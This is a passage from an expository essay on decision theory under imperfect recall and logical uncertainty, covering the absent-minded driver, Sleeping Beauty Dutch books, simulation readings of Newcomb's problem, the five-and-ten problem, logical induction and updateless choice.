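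Suppose first that he can't act at random, so he must exit at every opportunity or never. Always exiting earns 0, so he plans to drive on to the motel. When he reaches an exit, however, he thinks it equally likely to be the first or the second, so exiting now seems to be worth 2. He wants to change his plan, although his preferences are the same and he always knew he would reach an exit. If he then infers that he would have left at an earlier exit too, he must be at the first one and should drive on after all. Piccione and Rubinstein saw a conflict here between the principle that nobody needs to reconsider the best plan unless their information or preferences change and the principle that one should always maximise expected value given one's present beliefs.

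The driver can do better by acting at random. Let p be the probability that he drives on, with a fresh draw at each exit. Judged from the bar, this policy is worth

(1 − p) × 0 + p(1 − p) × 4 + p² × 1 = 4p − 3p².

Tossing a coin at each exit gives an expected payoff of 1.25, and the best policy, p = 2/3, gives 4/3. An updateless agent needs no further calculation. Dai introduced the example to LessWrong readers in *The Absent-Minded Driver*, where he warned them against explaining disagreement by assuming that other people are crazy. He wrote that they couldn't know they were avoiding other people's mistakes unless they understood how those mistakes happen.

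An agent who does update has to ask whether the best policy still looks best from the road. With p = 2/3, the driver always reaches the first exit and reaches the second two thirds of the time. A thirder counts visits, so the probability that he is at the first exit is 1 ÷ (1 + 2/3), or 3/5. A causal reasoner changes only what he does now and assumes that he follows the policy everywhere else. Arriving at the second exit with that policy is worth 1/3 × 4 + 2/3 × 1 = 2, so his two acts are worth:

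- exit now: 3/5 × 0 + 2/5 × 4 = 8/5
- drive on now: 3/5 × 2 + 2/5 × 1 = 8/5

They are worth the same, so he has no reason to depart from the policy.

An evidential reasoner assumes that he does the same at both exits. If he holds the thirder's beliefs fixed while he considers a new value of p, the policy seems to be worth

3/5 × (4p − 3p²) + 2/5 × (4 − 3p).

This is greatest at p = 1/3, where it equals 9/5. He therefore changes his policy, which lowers its value from 4/3 to 1 as judged from the bar. The new policy makes him less likely to be at the second exit, so he might revise his beliefs and choose again. Repeating this leads him to p = 4/9, worth about 1.19. If he instead lets his beliefs vary with each policy he considers, he chooses a p of about 0.53, worth about 1.28. Neither method returns him to 2/3, because both count the second visit twice, as the overpaying thirder does.

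A halfer counts complete journeys. With p = 2/3, a third of journeys end at the first exit and the rest include both exits. The halfer divides the probability of the longer journeys equally between the two exits, so he gives a probability of 2/3 to being at the first. A causal halfer then values driving on at 5/3 and exiting at 4/3, so he abandons the best policy. An evidential halfer keeps it because every journey reaches an exit, which makes his calculation the same as the one he made in the bar.

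| Belief that this is the first exit | Causal decision theory | Evidential decision theory |
|---|---|---|
| Thirder, 3/5 | Keeps the best policy | Changes it |
| Halfer, 2/3 | Changes it | Keeps the best policy |

Some readers denied there was a paradox. Aumann, Hart and Perry, in *The Absent-Minded Driver*, accept that the driver has different things to consider in the bar and on the road, but find no inconsistency between them. Itzhak Gilboa, in *A Comment on the Absent-Minded Driver Paradox*, argues that one should describe such problems so that nobody faces the same decision point twice on one journey.

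One way to do this is to imagine two drivers, with a coin toss determining which of them decides at the first exit. The other takes over if the first drives on. If both drive on with probability p = 2/3, each has a probability of 1/2 of deciding at the first exit and 1/3 of deciding at the second. A driver whose turn comes should therefore give the first exit a probability of 1/2 ÷ 5/6, or 3/5. This is the thirder's answer, and it follows from ordinary conditional probability because each driver knows who he is. It is good evidence for thirding if the two-driver problem is the same as the original, which a halfer can deny. The formal question is still open to discussion. *On the Foundations of Dynamic Games and Probability* (2025) finds no contradiction in absent-mindedness itself under classical decision theory, and distinguishes it from the practice of modelling it as crossing one set of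 indistinguishable situations twice.

### Why the pairs match

The driver's case is an instance of a general result. *The Value of Recall in Extensive-Form Games* (2024) defines an agent as having perfect recall if any two situations it can't tell apart follow the same sequence of its own earlier situations and acts. Neither the driver nor Beauty has perfect recall. Generalised thirding extends the thirder's rule to such agents. It sets the probability of being in a certain situation to the expected number of times the agent is in it, divided by the expected number of times the agent is in any situation that looks the same. Cooper and colleagues treat "generalised thirding" as another name for the self-indication assumption.

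Piccione and Rubinstein proved that a causal reasoner with these beliefs has no reason to depart from the *ex ante* optimal policy. The proof assumes that nothing depends on the agent's choice except through the agent's own acts or those of exact copies. Jessica Taylor stated a version of the result for updateless decision theory in 2016.

The reason is easiest to see by looking at slopes. Suppose the agent makes one act very slightly more probable in every situation that looks the same. The change may alter what it does in one place, but it is far less likely to alter what it does in two. The effect on the policy's value is therefore almost exactly the sum of the effects of changing one decision at a time. Those single changes are what a causal reasoner considers, and the thirder weights each by how often it would come up. For the driver, the slope of 4p − 3p² is 4 − 6p. A causal thirder's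 estimate of how much better it is to drive on than to exit is

(4 − 6p) ÷ (1 + p),

where 1 + p is the expected number of exits he reaches. At the top of the curve the slope is zero, so the estimate is zero too.

Caspar Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer used this relation in 2022 to describe every policy that a causal thirder would keep. In *The Computational Complexity of Single-Player Imperfect-Recall Games*, Tewolde, Oesterheld and colleagues (2023) proved that these policies are exactly the Karush-Kuhn-Tucker points of the problem of maximising the policy's value. At such a point, the value has no upward slope in any permitted direction. Every maximum is such a point, but so are some much worse policies.

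A simplified version of an example by Tewolde and colleagues shows how bad such a policy can be. A forgetful player wins 5 if she chooses left the first time and right the second, and nothing otherwise. A third option ends the game with nothing. If she always plans to take the third option, changing one decision can't win the prize, so a causal thirder sees no reason to change. Choosing left and right with equal probability would earn 5/4 on average.

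An evidential halfer would notice this, because she considers changing what she does on both occasions. In general, an evidential halfer would keep every *ex ante* optimal policy, and a causal thirder would keep every policy that an evidential halfer would keep. Neither converse holds. An evidential halfer can keep a suboptimal policy when improving it requires changing what she does in two distinguishable situations at once. In Dai's problem, two numbered copies win $10 each if they choose different letters. If each tosses a coin to choose, they win $5 each on average, and neither can improve on this by changing its own choice alone. Dai's repair, which has the agent choose the whole policy at once, addresses the same difficulty.

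Adding an opponent can leave a game with imperfect recall without a Nash equilibrium, a combination of strategies in which neither player could gain by changing strategy alone. In a penalty shoot-out described in *Imperfect-Recall Games* (2024), a shooter facing a goalkeeper picks a side before the whistle, forgets it, and picks again before kicking. She can score only if the two choices match. If she randomises separately each time, the game has no Nash equilibrium. In *On Equilibria in Games with Imperfect Recall*, Lambert, Marple and Shoham (2018) extended Piccione and Rubinstein's approach to several players and proved that every finite game has equilibria of the weaker kinds they define.

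### Bets that always lose

Philosophers reached the same pairings through Dutch books. *A Dutch Book against Sleeping Beauties Who Are Evidential Decision Theorists* (Conitzer 2015) describes one that Christopher Hitchcock constructed against halfers in 2004. On Sunday, Beauty can take a bet that wins 15 if the coin lands tails and loses 15 if it lands heads. Each time she wakes, she can take a bet that wins 10 on heads and loses 10 on tails. A causal halfer considers all of these bets fair, and a small adjustment makes them attractive. If she takes every one, she loses 5 however the coin lands.

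Kai Draper and Joel Pust replied in 2008 that an evidential halfer escapes. She expects to bet the same way at every waking, so for her the waking bet means winning 10 on heads or losing 20 on tails, and she refuses it. Rachael Briggs, whose bets against evidential thirders DiGiovanni discusses, also proved a positive result in 2010. Causal thirders and evidential halfers are both safe from Dutch books, in the original experiment and in many variants of it. For each possible world W, let C(W) be the halfer's probability, N(W) the number of wakings and X(W) the gain or loss from one bet. Both kinds of reasoner accept when

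Σ C(W) × N(W) × X(W) > 0.

The causal thirder accounts for the number of wakings in her probabilities, whereas the evidential halfer accounts for it in her winnings. A reasoner who accounts for it twice, or not at all, is open to a sure loss. Such a Dutch book therefore counts against a combination of beliefs and decision theory rather than either one alone.

These arguments are fair only if the bookmaker knows no more than Beauty does, so he must be someone who could go to sleep and lose his memory alongside her. Hitchcock illustrated this with another set of bets, which appears to guarantee thirders a loss. The scheme works only if the bookmaker offers the second bet on Monday and withholds it on Tuesday. A sensible thirder would infer from the offer that it was Monday, and refuse.

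Conitzer found a fair set of bets that defeats evidential reasoners whether they are halfers or thirders. Briggs's proof assumes that all of Beauty's wakings look the same, so he gave them different colours. Beauty wakes on both days. One coin makes Monday's room white or black. A second coin makes Tuesday's room either grey or the opposite of Monday's colour. Before the experiment she can take one bet on the second coin, and in every white or black room, but never in a grey one, she can take another:

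| | Tuesday's room is grey | Tuesday's room is the opposite colour |
|---|---|---|
| First bet | +22 | −20 |
| Second bet, each time | −24 | +9 |
| Times she can take the second bet | 1 | 2 |
| Total if she takes every bet | −2 | −2 |

Suppose Beauty wakes in a white room. Three of the four coin combinations include a white room, and each includes exactly one, so halfers and thirders both give each of these combinations a probability of 1/3. In two of those three, the second coin came up "opposite". The room's colour makes no difference to what she should do, so an evidential reasoner treats accepting now as evidence that she also accepts in black rooms. She values the second bet at 2/3 × 18 − 1/3 × 24 = +4 and takes it. A causal reasoner values it at 2/3 × 9 − 1/3 × 24 = −2 and refuses.

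The evidential reasoner considers the wrong set of black rooms. Waking in a white room rules out the one combination in which a bet in a black room loses, so black-room bets look better to her than they are. She could avoid this mistake by denying that her choice in a white room is evidence of what she would do in a black one. Conitzer finds this unreasonable, and compares it to seeing someone treat a person on her left kindly and concluding nothing about how she treats people on her right.

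This limits the theorem about evidential halfers, which assumes that a choice in one kind of situation is no evidence about choices in any other. Real agents who reason alike in similar situations often violate that assumption. Conitzer also gives a version without memory loss, in which two people who think alike wake in different rooms and bet from a joint account. It has the same structure as Psy-Kosh's version of the green-room dilemma, which uses marbles instead of copies. An updateless agent avoids the loss because a policy of taking the second bet is worth −3 before the experiment. Conitzer calls the argument a serious blow to evidential decision theory, though he doubts that it applies where the act is evidence about something in the environment, such as a predictor's decision.

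### Good results from bad beliefs

*Can rational choice guide us to correct de se beliefs?* (Conitzer 2015) shows how using results like these to settle what Beauty should believe can go wrong. Beauty wakes three times without remembering earlier wakings, and each time she presses left or right. She receives $200 if she never presses right, $300 if she presses it once, nothing if twice and $100 if three times. There is no coin, so halfers and thirders have nothing to disagree about. If Beauty is sure that she presses the same button on both other days, pressing right today earns her $100 more than pressing left, whichever button that is. A causal reasoner therefore presses right every day and gets $100, when pressing left every day would have earned $200.

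Now suppose a biased coin is tossed before the game. With probability 99% the game goes ahead as before, and otherwise Beauty gets $100 each time she presses left. If she mistakenly swaps the two probabilities, she presses left and earns more on average, but that does not make her belief correct.

Piccione and Rubinstein's theorem still holds here, because it allows Beauty to randomise. In the game without the coin, the best policy is to press right about 15% of the time, which earns about $221 on average. A causal reasoner who expected to follow that policy would be content to keep it, but she would also keep a policy of always pressing right if she expected to follow that one. The theorem guarantees that the best policy is among these stable policies, but it doesn't give her a way to reach it.

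The difficulty disappears in what Conitzer calls additive games, where each act's contribution to the payoff is independent of the other acts and no act affects later wakings. A series of separate bets is an additive game. In these games, a causal thirder always gets the highest possible expected total, while a causal halfer sometimes gets less. This is the best betting argument for thirding, but Conitzer doesn't think it settles the question. An evidential halfer can cite the same bets in her favour, at least when all the wakings look alike.

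### Newcomb's problem from inside the prediction

The theorems so far concern agents that meet the same decision more than once. Newcomb's problem may also be like this, although the agent seems to choose only once. The predictor may work by simulating the agent, and then the agent can't be sure that it isn't the simulation. Several writers suggested this, including Scott Aaronson in 2005.

The possibility gives a causal decision theorist a reason to take one box. If the agent is the simulation, taking one box causes the predictor to put in the million. If it is the real agent, taking one box costs $1,000. Cooper and colleagues calculate that at even odds, one-boxing is better by

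½ × $1,000,000 − ½ × $1,000 = $499,500.

The probability of being the simulation could be much lower, since anything above 1 in 1,001 is enough. The argument assumes that a simulated agent cares about what the real one receives. It also differs from functional decision theory, in which the agent regards one decision as settling both the prediction and the real choice. Here the agent believes it controls only one of them and doesn't know which.

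The argument also works for an imperfect predictor. Suppose the predictor tosses a coin. On heads it fills the box at random, and on tails it simulates the agent and fills the box if the simulation takes one box. Its prediction is right 75% of the time. The agent chooses once after heads and twice after tails, just as Beauty wakes once after heads and twice after tails. A halfer assigns probability 1/4 to being the simulation and a thirder assigns 1/3, and with so much money at stake both take one box.

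Causal thirders and causal halfers can choose differently when the predictor is barely better than chance. Suppose it runs the simulation rarely enough to be right with probability r overall. A causal thirder takes one box when r is above 0.5005, exactly where one-boxing becomes the better policy. A causal halfer does so only when r is above about 0.5010. The range in which the halfer chooses wrongly is tiny, but it shows that a causal decision theorist needs the right belief rule to match the best policy exactly.

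Many predictors don't simulate anybody, so Cooper and colleagues asked which kinds of dependence one can redescribe as simulation. Their main example is a prisoner's dilemma between twins, Dorothea and Theodora. Theodora takes a drug that erases her memory and decides twice, and she counts as cooperating only if she cooperates both times. Dorothea's payoffs are:

| | Theodora cooperates both times | Theodora defects at least once |
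|---|---|---|
| Dorothea cooperates | 3 | 0 |
| Dorothea defects | 5 | 2 |

Let p be the probability that Dorothea cooperates, and F(p) the probability that Theodora cooperates on each occasion. In the first version,

F(p) = 1/6 + 2p² − (4/3)p³.

Theodora would behave exactly this way if she ran three simulations of Dorothea each time, then copied the majority's choice with probability 5/6 and did the opposite otherwise. That makes six simulations and one real Dorothea, so a thirder Dorothea assigns probability 6/7 to being simulated. The best policy is to cooperate about 88% of the time, which is worth about 2.19. A causal thirder would stick with this policy, but she would also stick with always defecting, worth about 2.08, or with cooperating about 36% of the time, which is the worst policy of all.

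An exact redescription exists only if F can be written as a polynomial with no negative coefficients in the probabilities of both acts. In the second version, Theodora's response involves a square root, so no fixed number of simulations can reproduce it exactly. Simulations can still approximate any continuous response as closely as one likes. Cooper and colleagues also offer a more direct method, which they call generalised generalised thirding. It works whenever the response has a well-defined slope everywhere.

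The method gives each part of the world that depends on the agent a weight, ρ, for how strongly it responds to small changes in the agent's policy. A second quantity specifies what that part would do if the agent "were" it and chose a certain act. The probability of being in situation s is then

P(s) = ρ(s) × n(s) ÷ Σ ρ(s′) × n(s′),

where n(s) is the expected number of times s occurs and the sum runs over all the situations. Ordinary generalised thirding is the special case in which everything that depends on the agent is an exact copy with weight 1. Cooper and colleagues proved that a causal reasoner with these beliefs keeps a policy exactly when no small change of policy leads uphill. The *ex ante* optimal policy is therefore always one that such a reasoner would keep.

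In the second version of the twins' problem, Dorothea is also on medication that makes her choose at random a fifth of the time. The weights are 0.8 for Dorothea and 2 for each of Theodora's two decisions, so Dorothea assigns probability 0.8/4.8, or 1/6, to being Dorothea. If she is Theodora, cooperating gains 3 × 0.2 on average, and if she is Dorothea, it loses 2. The expected gain from cooperating is therefore 5/6 × 0.6 − 1/6 × 2, or 1/6, so she always cooperates, which is the best policy.

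It is doubtful that these probabilities are beliefs in the usual sense. Suppose that, in the first version, Theodora also ran a fourth simulation each time and ignored it. Dorothea's probability of being simulated would rise from 6/7 to 8/9, but she would keep exactly the same policies. If a probability can change without affecting which policies she would keep, it is hard to see what fact it is about. Cooper and colleagues also have to let agents assign probability to situations that the agents' own observations seem to rule out. If the twins wear shoes of different colours, Dorothea can look down and see who she is, and a causal reasoner who took that evidence at face value would defect. An agent that ignores the shoes is already partly updateless. Cooper and colleagues say openly that they are looking for beliefs that would justify good policies.

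The method also fails when a predictor's response jumps, because there is then no slope from which to calculate a weight. For example, a predictor might fill the box if the agent is certain to take one box and leave it empty otherwise. Cooper and colleagues proved that for at least one problem with a jump, no reasonable theory of self-locating belief makes the best policy acceptable to a causal reasoner. Under a reasonable theory, an agent must give some probability to being any exact copy of itself that might exist, and expect that copy to be likelier to do whatever it does itself. It must also give no probability to situations that can't occur. Their positive results also require the different parts of the world to randomise independently each time they act. So changing what an agent believes about its location can often, but not always, substitute for changing its decision theory.

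### What the agent has to work out

These results also have practical uses. Tewolde and colleagues mention an AI driving assistant that takes over when a human makes a serious error. It must judge how good the driver is, but privacy rules may forbid it to store anything about that person. Developers may also simulate an AI agent to check that it will behave well once deployed, which makes the simulation reading of Newcomb's problem an ordinary engineering situation. Recent work has moved towards computation. *Decision Making under Imperfect Recall* (2026) studies algorithms and benchmarks for such problems, building on their close equivalence to maximising a polynomial.

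Maximising a polynomial is simple for the driver but very hard in general. Finding the best policy for a forgetful agent is NP-hard, so no known method is fast in every case. Tewolde and colleagues showed that the problem is NP-hard even if the agent faces only one kind of situation. A policy that a causal thirder would keep is easier to find. If the agent accepts a moderate margin of error, *Imperfect-Recall Games* gives methods whose running time grows only polynomially with the size of the problem. The same holds for policies that an evidential halfer would keep, provided the number of acts available in each situation is fixed. Tewolde and colleagues ask whether this is a reason to prefer the causal pair for some purposes. It may be a reason for an engineer, but how quickly a program can find a stable policy is not evidence about which day it is when Beauty wakes.

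The hardness results also show that the theorems linking self-locating belief to choice assume a logically omniscient agent. To use generalised thirding, an agent must know its own policy and calculate exactly how often each situation arises under it. An agent with limited time may be unable to do this in a large problem. It would then be uncertain about the result of a calculation, like someone asked about a distant digit of pi. Generalised thirding does not help with this uncertainty, because it divides probability only among situations that can occur under the policy.

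The simulation theorems have the same gap in a different place. Cooper and colleagues start from a function that specifies how the predictor or the twin will respond to every policy the agent might have. They use it to derive the weights and prove that the best policy is stable. Dai left the task of supplying such a function to his mathematical intuition subroutine.

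## Updateless choice when the unknown is a mathematical fact

The placeholder in Dai's algorithm stands for what is usually called a theory of logical uncertainty. Such a theory would have to assign probabilities to the results of calculations the agent hasn't finished, and make sense of questions about outputs the agent will never return. An updateless agent also needs to know which of its probabilities to act on, since they change as it calculates.

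### The five-and-ten problem

An agent can take a $5 bill or a $10 bill and cares only about money. Demski and Garrabrant use this choice to show how a program that reasons about itself can go wrong. The agent, A, has its own source code and that of its world, U. The world pays $5 if A returns 5 and $10 if A returns 10. Before choosing, A spends a long time looking for proofs of statements of the form

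"if A returns 5, then U pays x, and if A returns 10, then U pays y",

where x and y can each be 0, 5 or 10. If it finds a proof of one in which x is greater than y, it takes the $5. Otherwise it takes the $10.

If the search is long enough, the agent always takes the $5, even though this procedure looks safe. The reason is Löb's theorem (1955). If one can prove that a statement is true if it is provable, then one can prove the statement. Let P be the statement "if A returns 5, then U pays 5, and if A returns 10, then U pays 0".

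1. Suppose P is provable. A will eventually find a proof, and since 5 is more than 0, it will take the $5.
2. U then pays 5, so the first half of P is true.
3. A doesn't return 10, so the "if" part of the second half is false. In ordinary logic, that makes the second half true as well.
4. So P is true if it is provable. This reasoning is itself something A can prove, and by Löb's theorem P is therefore provable.
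5. A finds the proof and takes the $5.

Demski and Garrabrant call this a spurious proof, although every step in it is correct. The agent has proved that if it takes the $10 it gets nothing, which is true only because it won't take the $10. More thinking won't help, because the agent has no false belief to correct.

The agent could search for proofs about the payoffs, shortest first, and take the bill with the higher proven payoff. It then takes the $10, because the straightforward proof is very short. But spurious proofs can be short too, and making the world's code more complicated hardly lengthens them, so in a complicated enough world the agent finds a spurious proof first.

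*Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein 2014) describes a version of updateless decision theory that avoids this trap. It goes through the possible outcomes from best to worst. For each outcome, it checks every policy in turn to see whether Peano arithmetic, a standard set of axioms for the whole numbers, proves that the policy leads to that outcome. It adopts the first policy for which there is such a proof.

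In the five-and-ten problem, the agent might first look for a proof that taking the $5 bill leads to having $10. Arithmetic could prove this only if it also proved that the agent never takes the $5 bill. But if the agent found a proof that the $5 bill leads to $10, it would take that bill, and arithmetic would be inconsistent. So if arithmetic is consistent, no such proof exists. The agent then moves on to the $10 bill, finds the straightforward proof that taking it leads to having $10, and takes it.

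The trick requires an oracle that can tell the agent when no proof exists, which no computer can do in general. It doesn't work for gambles, because nobody can prove that a gamble leads to one particular outcome. It also protects only an agent that runs this procedure. Suppose a program always returns "low", in a world where "high" is worth 3, "medium" 2 and "low" 1. We can prove in arithmetic that the program never returns "medium", and therefore also that if it returned "medium" it would get 3. The procedure may then pick "medium" as the program's best option. Soares and Fallenstein wonder whether such a program counts as an agent, and whether a rock with "low" written on it would.

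### Conditioning on something that won't happen

An obvious remedy is to use probabilities instead of proofs. Evidential decision theory weighs outcomes by the conditional probability P(S | A) = P(S and A) ÷ P(A). But an agent that is certain it won't take the $10 gives that act a probability of zero, so P(S | A) is 0 ÷ 0, which is undefined. A logically omniscient agent that knew its own source code would always have this problem.

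Making the agent slightly unsure of itself gives the formula a value, but often a misleading one. Demski and Garrabrant imagine an agent that nearly always takes the left-hand path and would go right only if a cosmic ray damaged its circuits. Given that it goes right, it has probably gone insane, with many other bad consequences, so the left-hand path looks better. This is a bad reason to go left, because the agent wanted to know what would happen if it went right in good working order, and the conditional probability mostly reflects cases where it is damaged.

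Another remedy is to make the agent try every act occasionally, at times it can't predict. If it faces the five-and-ten problem often enough, it will learn what the $10 bill is worth. This fails when other people respond to what the agent is like. In Demski and Garrabrant's example, an agent applies for a job as a security guard, and the interviewer can read its source code. The interviewer may not foresee a theft that comes from a random trial, or may not think a single anomaly worth punishing. The agent could learn from such trials that stealing is worthwhile, although nobody would hire an agent whose policy was to steal.

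People have no trouble taking the $10 instead of the $5. Someone who asks what would happen if they took the $5 may reach an absurd answer, such as "I'd have to be blind", but this is harmless because the $5 is the worse option. A formal agent can reach an equally absurd conclusion about the better option. From this difference, Demski and Garrabrant infer that human decision-making includes something nobody yet understands. The problem also looks easy from outside, because someone describing it can imagine putting different agents into the same situation, but to do so they must already have separated the agent from the rest of the world.

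Things get harder when the world contains programs that merely resemble the agent. Suppose two players of a prisoner's dilemma get 2 each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect, while a lone defector gets 3 and a lone cooperator gets nothing. If the opponent does the same as the agent with probability r, the expected payoffs are:

- cooperate: 2r
- defect: r + 3(1 − r) = 3 − 2r

Cooperating is better when r, the probability that the opponent makes the same choice as the agent, is above 0.75. Soares and Fallenstein consider an opponent that matches the agent 80% of the time, which makes cooperating worth 1.6 and defecting 1.4. In this example r is given, but there is no theory of how to calculate it for two programs that different people wrote in different languages, or even of how to recognise that both run the same algorithm. Dai adds in *UDT shows that decision theory is more puzzling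 than ever* that humans are even worse off, because they can't read their own source code.

### Logical induction

A reasoner can't handle uncertainty about mathematics simply by starting with a probability for every statement and updating whenever somebody proves a theorem. By Gödel's first incompleteness theorem, no computable assignment of probabilities can be fully consistent with a theory as rich as arithmetic, so none of the reasoner's initial hypotheses is correct. Demski and Garrabrant note that as such a reasoner updates on more theorems, its probabilities swing wildly instead of settling on sensible values.

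*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) treats the reasoner's probabilities as prices in a market that opens every day. A share in a statement pays $1 if the statement is true, so a price of 30 cents means a probability of 30%. A theorem prover slowly adds to a list of proved statements. A trader is a strategy for buying and selling each day in response to that day's prices. It is efficiently computable if the time needed to work out its trades for day n grows only polynomially with n.

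The trader's holdings have a range of possible values, depending on which unsettled statements turn out to be true. The trader exploits the market if, over time, these values have a lower limit but no upper limit. The lower limit excludes traders who profit only by risking ever larger sums. A market meets the logical induction criterion if no efficiently computable trader exploits it.

A trader can help correct a market's prices without knowing any mathematics. Suppose a share in some statement costs 30 cents and a share in its denial costs 50. Anyone can buy both for 80 cents and be sure of getting a dollar, whatever the statement is. The market has to correct such prices eventually, or a trader that kept looking for them would make unlimited money.

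Garrabrant and colleagues proved that a computable algorithm can meet the criterion whatever theorem prover one attaches to it. They then derived many other results in much the same way, by describing a trader that would get rich if the result were false:

- Every price settles down. If one moved between 40 and 60 cents forever, a trader could keep buying low and selling high.
- In the limit, the prices obey the laws of probability.
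- A statement that nobody can refute from the axioms never has its price sink to zero in the limit.
- If a program can efficiently write out a list of theorems, the price of the nth theorem on day n approaches $1 as n grows, even if the proofs arrive much later.
- If no efficient strategy can pick out the digits of pi that are more likely to be 7, the price of "the nth digit is a 7" approaches ten cents. A trader who could always buy such shares for nine cents would gain about a penny on each.

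This answers the question of what someone should pay for a ticket on a distant digit, but only in theory. The algorithm's inventors call its running time "abysmal", and there is no computable bound on how long the prices take to become good, so on any particular day the price of a particular statement could be almost anything.

Garrabrant and colleagues also list several problems that their theory leaves open. One is how to decide what to think about. Users can't direct the algorithm towards a particular question, such as Goldbach's conjecture, but an agent that has to choose by a deadline needs to spend its time on calculations that affect the choice.

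A second open problem concerns old evidence. Astronomers knew that Mercury's orbit didn't fit Newton's equations long before Einstein found a theory that explained it, and scientists rightly counted the old observations in the theory's favour. An ideal Bayesian never discovers that old evidence supports a new theory, because it considers every hypothesis from the start. A logical inductor gets better at finding patterns in old data, but only by trying every efficient method in turn, which does little to explain how anyone invents a theory.

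Counterpossibles are also on the list. If someone had asked a mathematician in 1993 what would follow from Fermat's last theorem being false, the mathematician would have talked about certain unusual elliptic curves. After the proof, the strictly logical answer was that everything would follow, including 1 = 2. The first answer is plainly better. A logical inductor probably gives answers of that kind before the theorem is proved, but Garrabrant and colleagues couldn't prove that it does.

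The five-and-ten problem shows why the lack of a guarantee matters. Suppose an agent is going to take the $5, and the market's prices nearly reflect this. "The agent takes the $10 bill" is priced at a tenth of a cent, and "the agent takes the $10 bill and ends up with $10" at a hundredth of a cent. Both prices are very close to the correct value, zero, but dividing the second by the first gives only a 10% chance that taking the $10 bill yields $10. If the agent would otherwise get nothing from taking it, the bill seems to be worth $1, so the agent takes the $5. The theorems ensure that both prices approach zero, but they don't control their ratio.

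### A mugging with a digit of pi

Suppose the predictor in counterfactual mugging uses a distant digit of pi instead of a coin. If the digit is odd, the predictor asks the agent for $100. If the digit is even, the predictor pays the agent $10,000, but only if the agent would have paid the $100 on being told that the digit was odd.

Let q be the probability of an even digit that the agent uses to judge its policies. Compared with refusing, a policy of paying gains

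q × $10,000 − (1 − q) × $100,

which is positive when q is greater than 1/101. Someone who hasn't calculated the digit gives "even" a probability of one half, so paying gains $4,950 on average. If the prize depended on the digit being a 7, paying would still gain $910. If it depended on two particular digits both being 7s, paying would gain exactly $1, and with three digits it would lose about $90. But once the agent has calculated that the digit is odd, q is zero and paying simply costs $100.

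After a coin flip, the agent can at least say that the other result was possible. An odd digit of pi could not have been even, so an agent that pays is giving up money for the sake of a mathematically impossible case. This might seem to be a reason to apply updateless choice to coin flips but not to mathematical facts.

Demski and Garrabrant describe a card game that makes this less attractive. Alice gets a card that is equally likely to be high or low, and may show it to Bob. Bob, who is good at reasoning about Alice, then states his probability p that the card is high, and Alice loses p² dollars. If her card is low, showing it costs her nothing. But if she always shows low cards, Bob will know that a hidden card is high, and she will lose a dollar whenever her card is high, an average of 50 cents a game. If she never shows a card, Bob says one half and she loses 25 cents every time.

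This has the same structure as counterfactual mugging, since an Alice with a low card gives up 25 cents for the sake of the Alice with a high one. Now suppose that a computer calculates the card from a known starting number, as it might in an online game. Whichever card she didn't get was mathematically impossible. If she therefore stops caring about what would have happened with that card, she can't keep her own card secret from Bob.

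### How much calculation comes before the start

Logical updatelessness is the idea that an agent should act on the policy that looked best before it did the relevant calculations. It is obvious which point counts as "before" for a coin toss, but not for a digit of pi. A logical inductor's early prices are close to arbitrary, so an agent that goes back too far may find that it gave "even" a probability of 1/200 and refuse to pay for no good reason. If it doesn't go back far enough, it already knows the digit. It needs the period after it learned that even and odd digits are equally common but before it calculated this one. That period might last a long time for a very distant digit, but may not exist for the first digit after the decimal point, which is 1.

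Even if every question has a suitable period, that period will differ from one question to another. A point early enough that the agent doesn't yet know a particular digit may be too early for it to have understood what predictors are. The agent could avoid this by choosing a separate starting point for each question, but it would need a rule for choosing them and would have to apply that rule using what it knows now.

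Updateless choice also involves many more options. An agent that may receive any of 100 messages and can answer each with yes or no has 2^100 policies, or about 10^30, but only two acts once the message arrives. Demski and Garrabrant point out that the earlier self has to solve this larger problem despite having done less thinking. The earlier self must also foresee every situation in which the policy might apply, whereas a realistic agent keeps thinking of new possibilities.

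The pseudonymous writer Diffractor (2024) has tried to adapt the theory to agents with limited computing power in the series *UDT1.01*. Diffractor planned ten posts, with an algorithm in the eighth, but the series page lists only the first five. The fourth, *UDT1.01 Essential Miscellanea*, distinguishes several kinds of effects an act can have, including ordinary effects on the future, effects on the past through predictions, and effects on branches of possibility that didn't happen. If the last two kinds are rare, an agent could act normally most of the time and reserve limited computation for the exceptions. This is a sensible way to save effort, but the agent still needs some measure of how strongly its act influences the past and each of those other branches.

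Other work questions whether an agent should keep choosing by its initial beliefs. *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT* (Demski, 2024) describes a predictor that comes back every week, forever, and always uses the same coin toss or the same digit. If paying was right the first time, the same calculation makes it right every time. After 100 weeks, the agent has paid $10,000 to benefit a world in which the digit is different. Many people who would pay once begin to feel foolish about paying long before then.

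If the predictor uses a new digit each week, about half the digits will be even, so an agent that pays actually receives $10,000 about every other week and comes out $4,950 ahead per week on average. This justifies paying without appealing to impossible worlds. An agent could learn from experience that paying is profitable, and Demski wants a theory in which it does. Paying in a single mugging with a distant digit may seem reasonable partly because people think of it as one of a series like this.

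Demski's main complaint is that updateless agents may never learn what situation they are in. His example is similar to the case of the rival predictor who rewards people for refusing to pay. An agent starts out giving a 50% probability to a world where lizards richly reward ordinary updating. It will then refuse to pay predictors on Earth, however much evidence it has that it lives on Earth. Agents need to start with a wide range of hypotheses to learn, and that range will include many absurd ones like this.

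Demski considers a compromise called eventual learning, in which the agent acts updatelessly from a starting point that gradually moves forward, so it takes every fact into account after a delay. Such an agent could pay for each new digit and still stop paying for an old one. Demski doesn't claim that rationality requires this, and he considers the objection that an agent which updates will want to modify itself to stop updating. He replies that nobody has shown that updateless agents would choose not to modify themselves either. Researchers call a proof that agents would make this choice a tiling theorem. *Understanding Trust* treats a decision theory that recommends replacing itself as in some sense inconsistent, but in 2024 Demski knew of no tiling theorem for updateless decision theory.

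Demski's best argument concerns people who want to build an updateless AI and must give it starting probabilities. They want to use their own but have only narrowed these down to two candidates, and an AI that acts on the wrong one could cause a catastrophe. They would surely want the AI to find out which candidate is right and use it, instead of staying updateless about the question. Demski thinks people are in the same position as this AI, because they are still working out which starting probabilities they endorse. This seems right, and it means that "act on your starting probabilities" is incomplete advice even for someone who accepts updateless choice.

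He also suggests treating the starting probabilities as the result of a bargain between hypotheses, which would limit how much is sacrificed under the others for the sake of any one. He says this idea is still vague. LessWrong's *Open-Minded Updatelessness* page, last edited in May 2026, describes the general approach as allowing some changes in probabilities without fully updating on evidence. The most recent of the three posts it lists is Demski's *Geometric UDT*, from November 2025.

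### Races to commit

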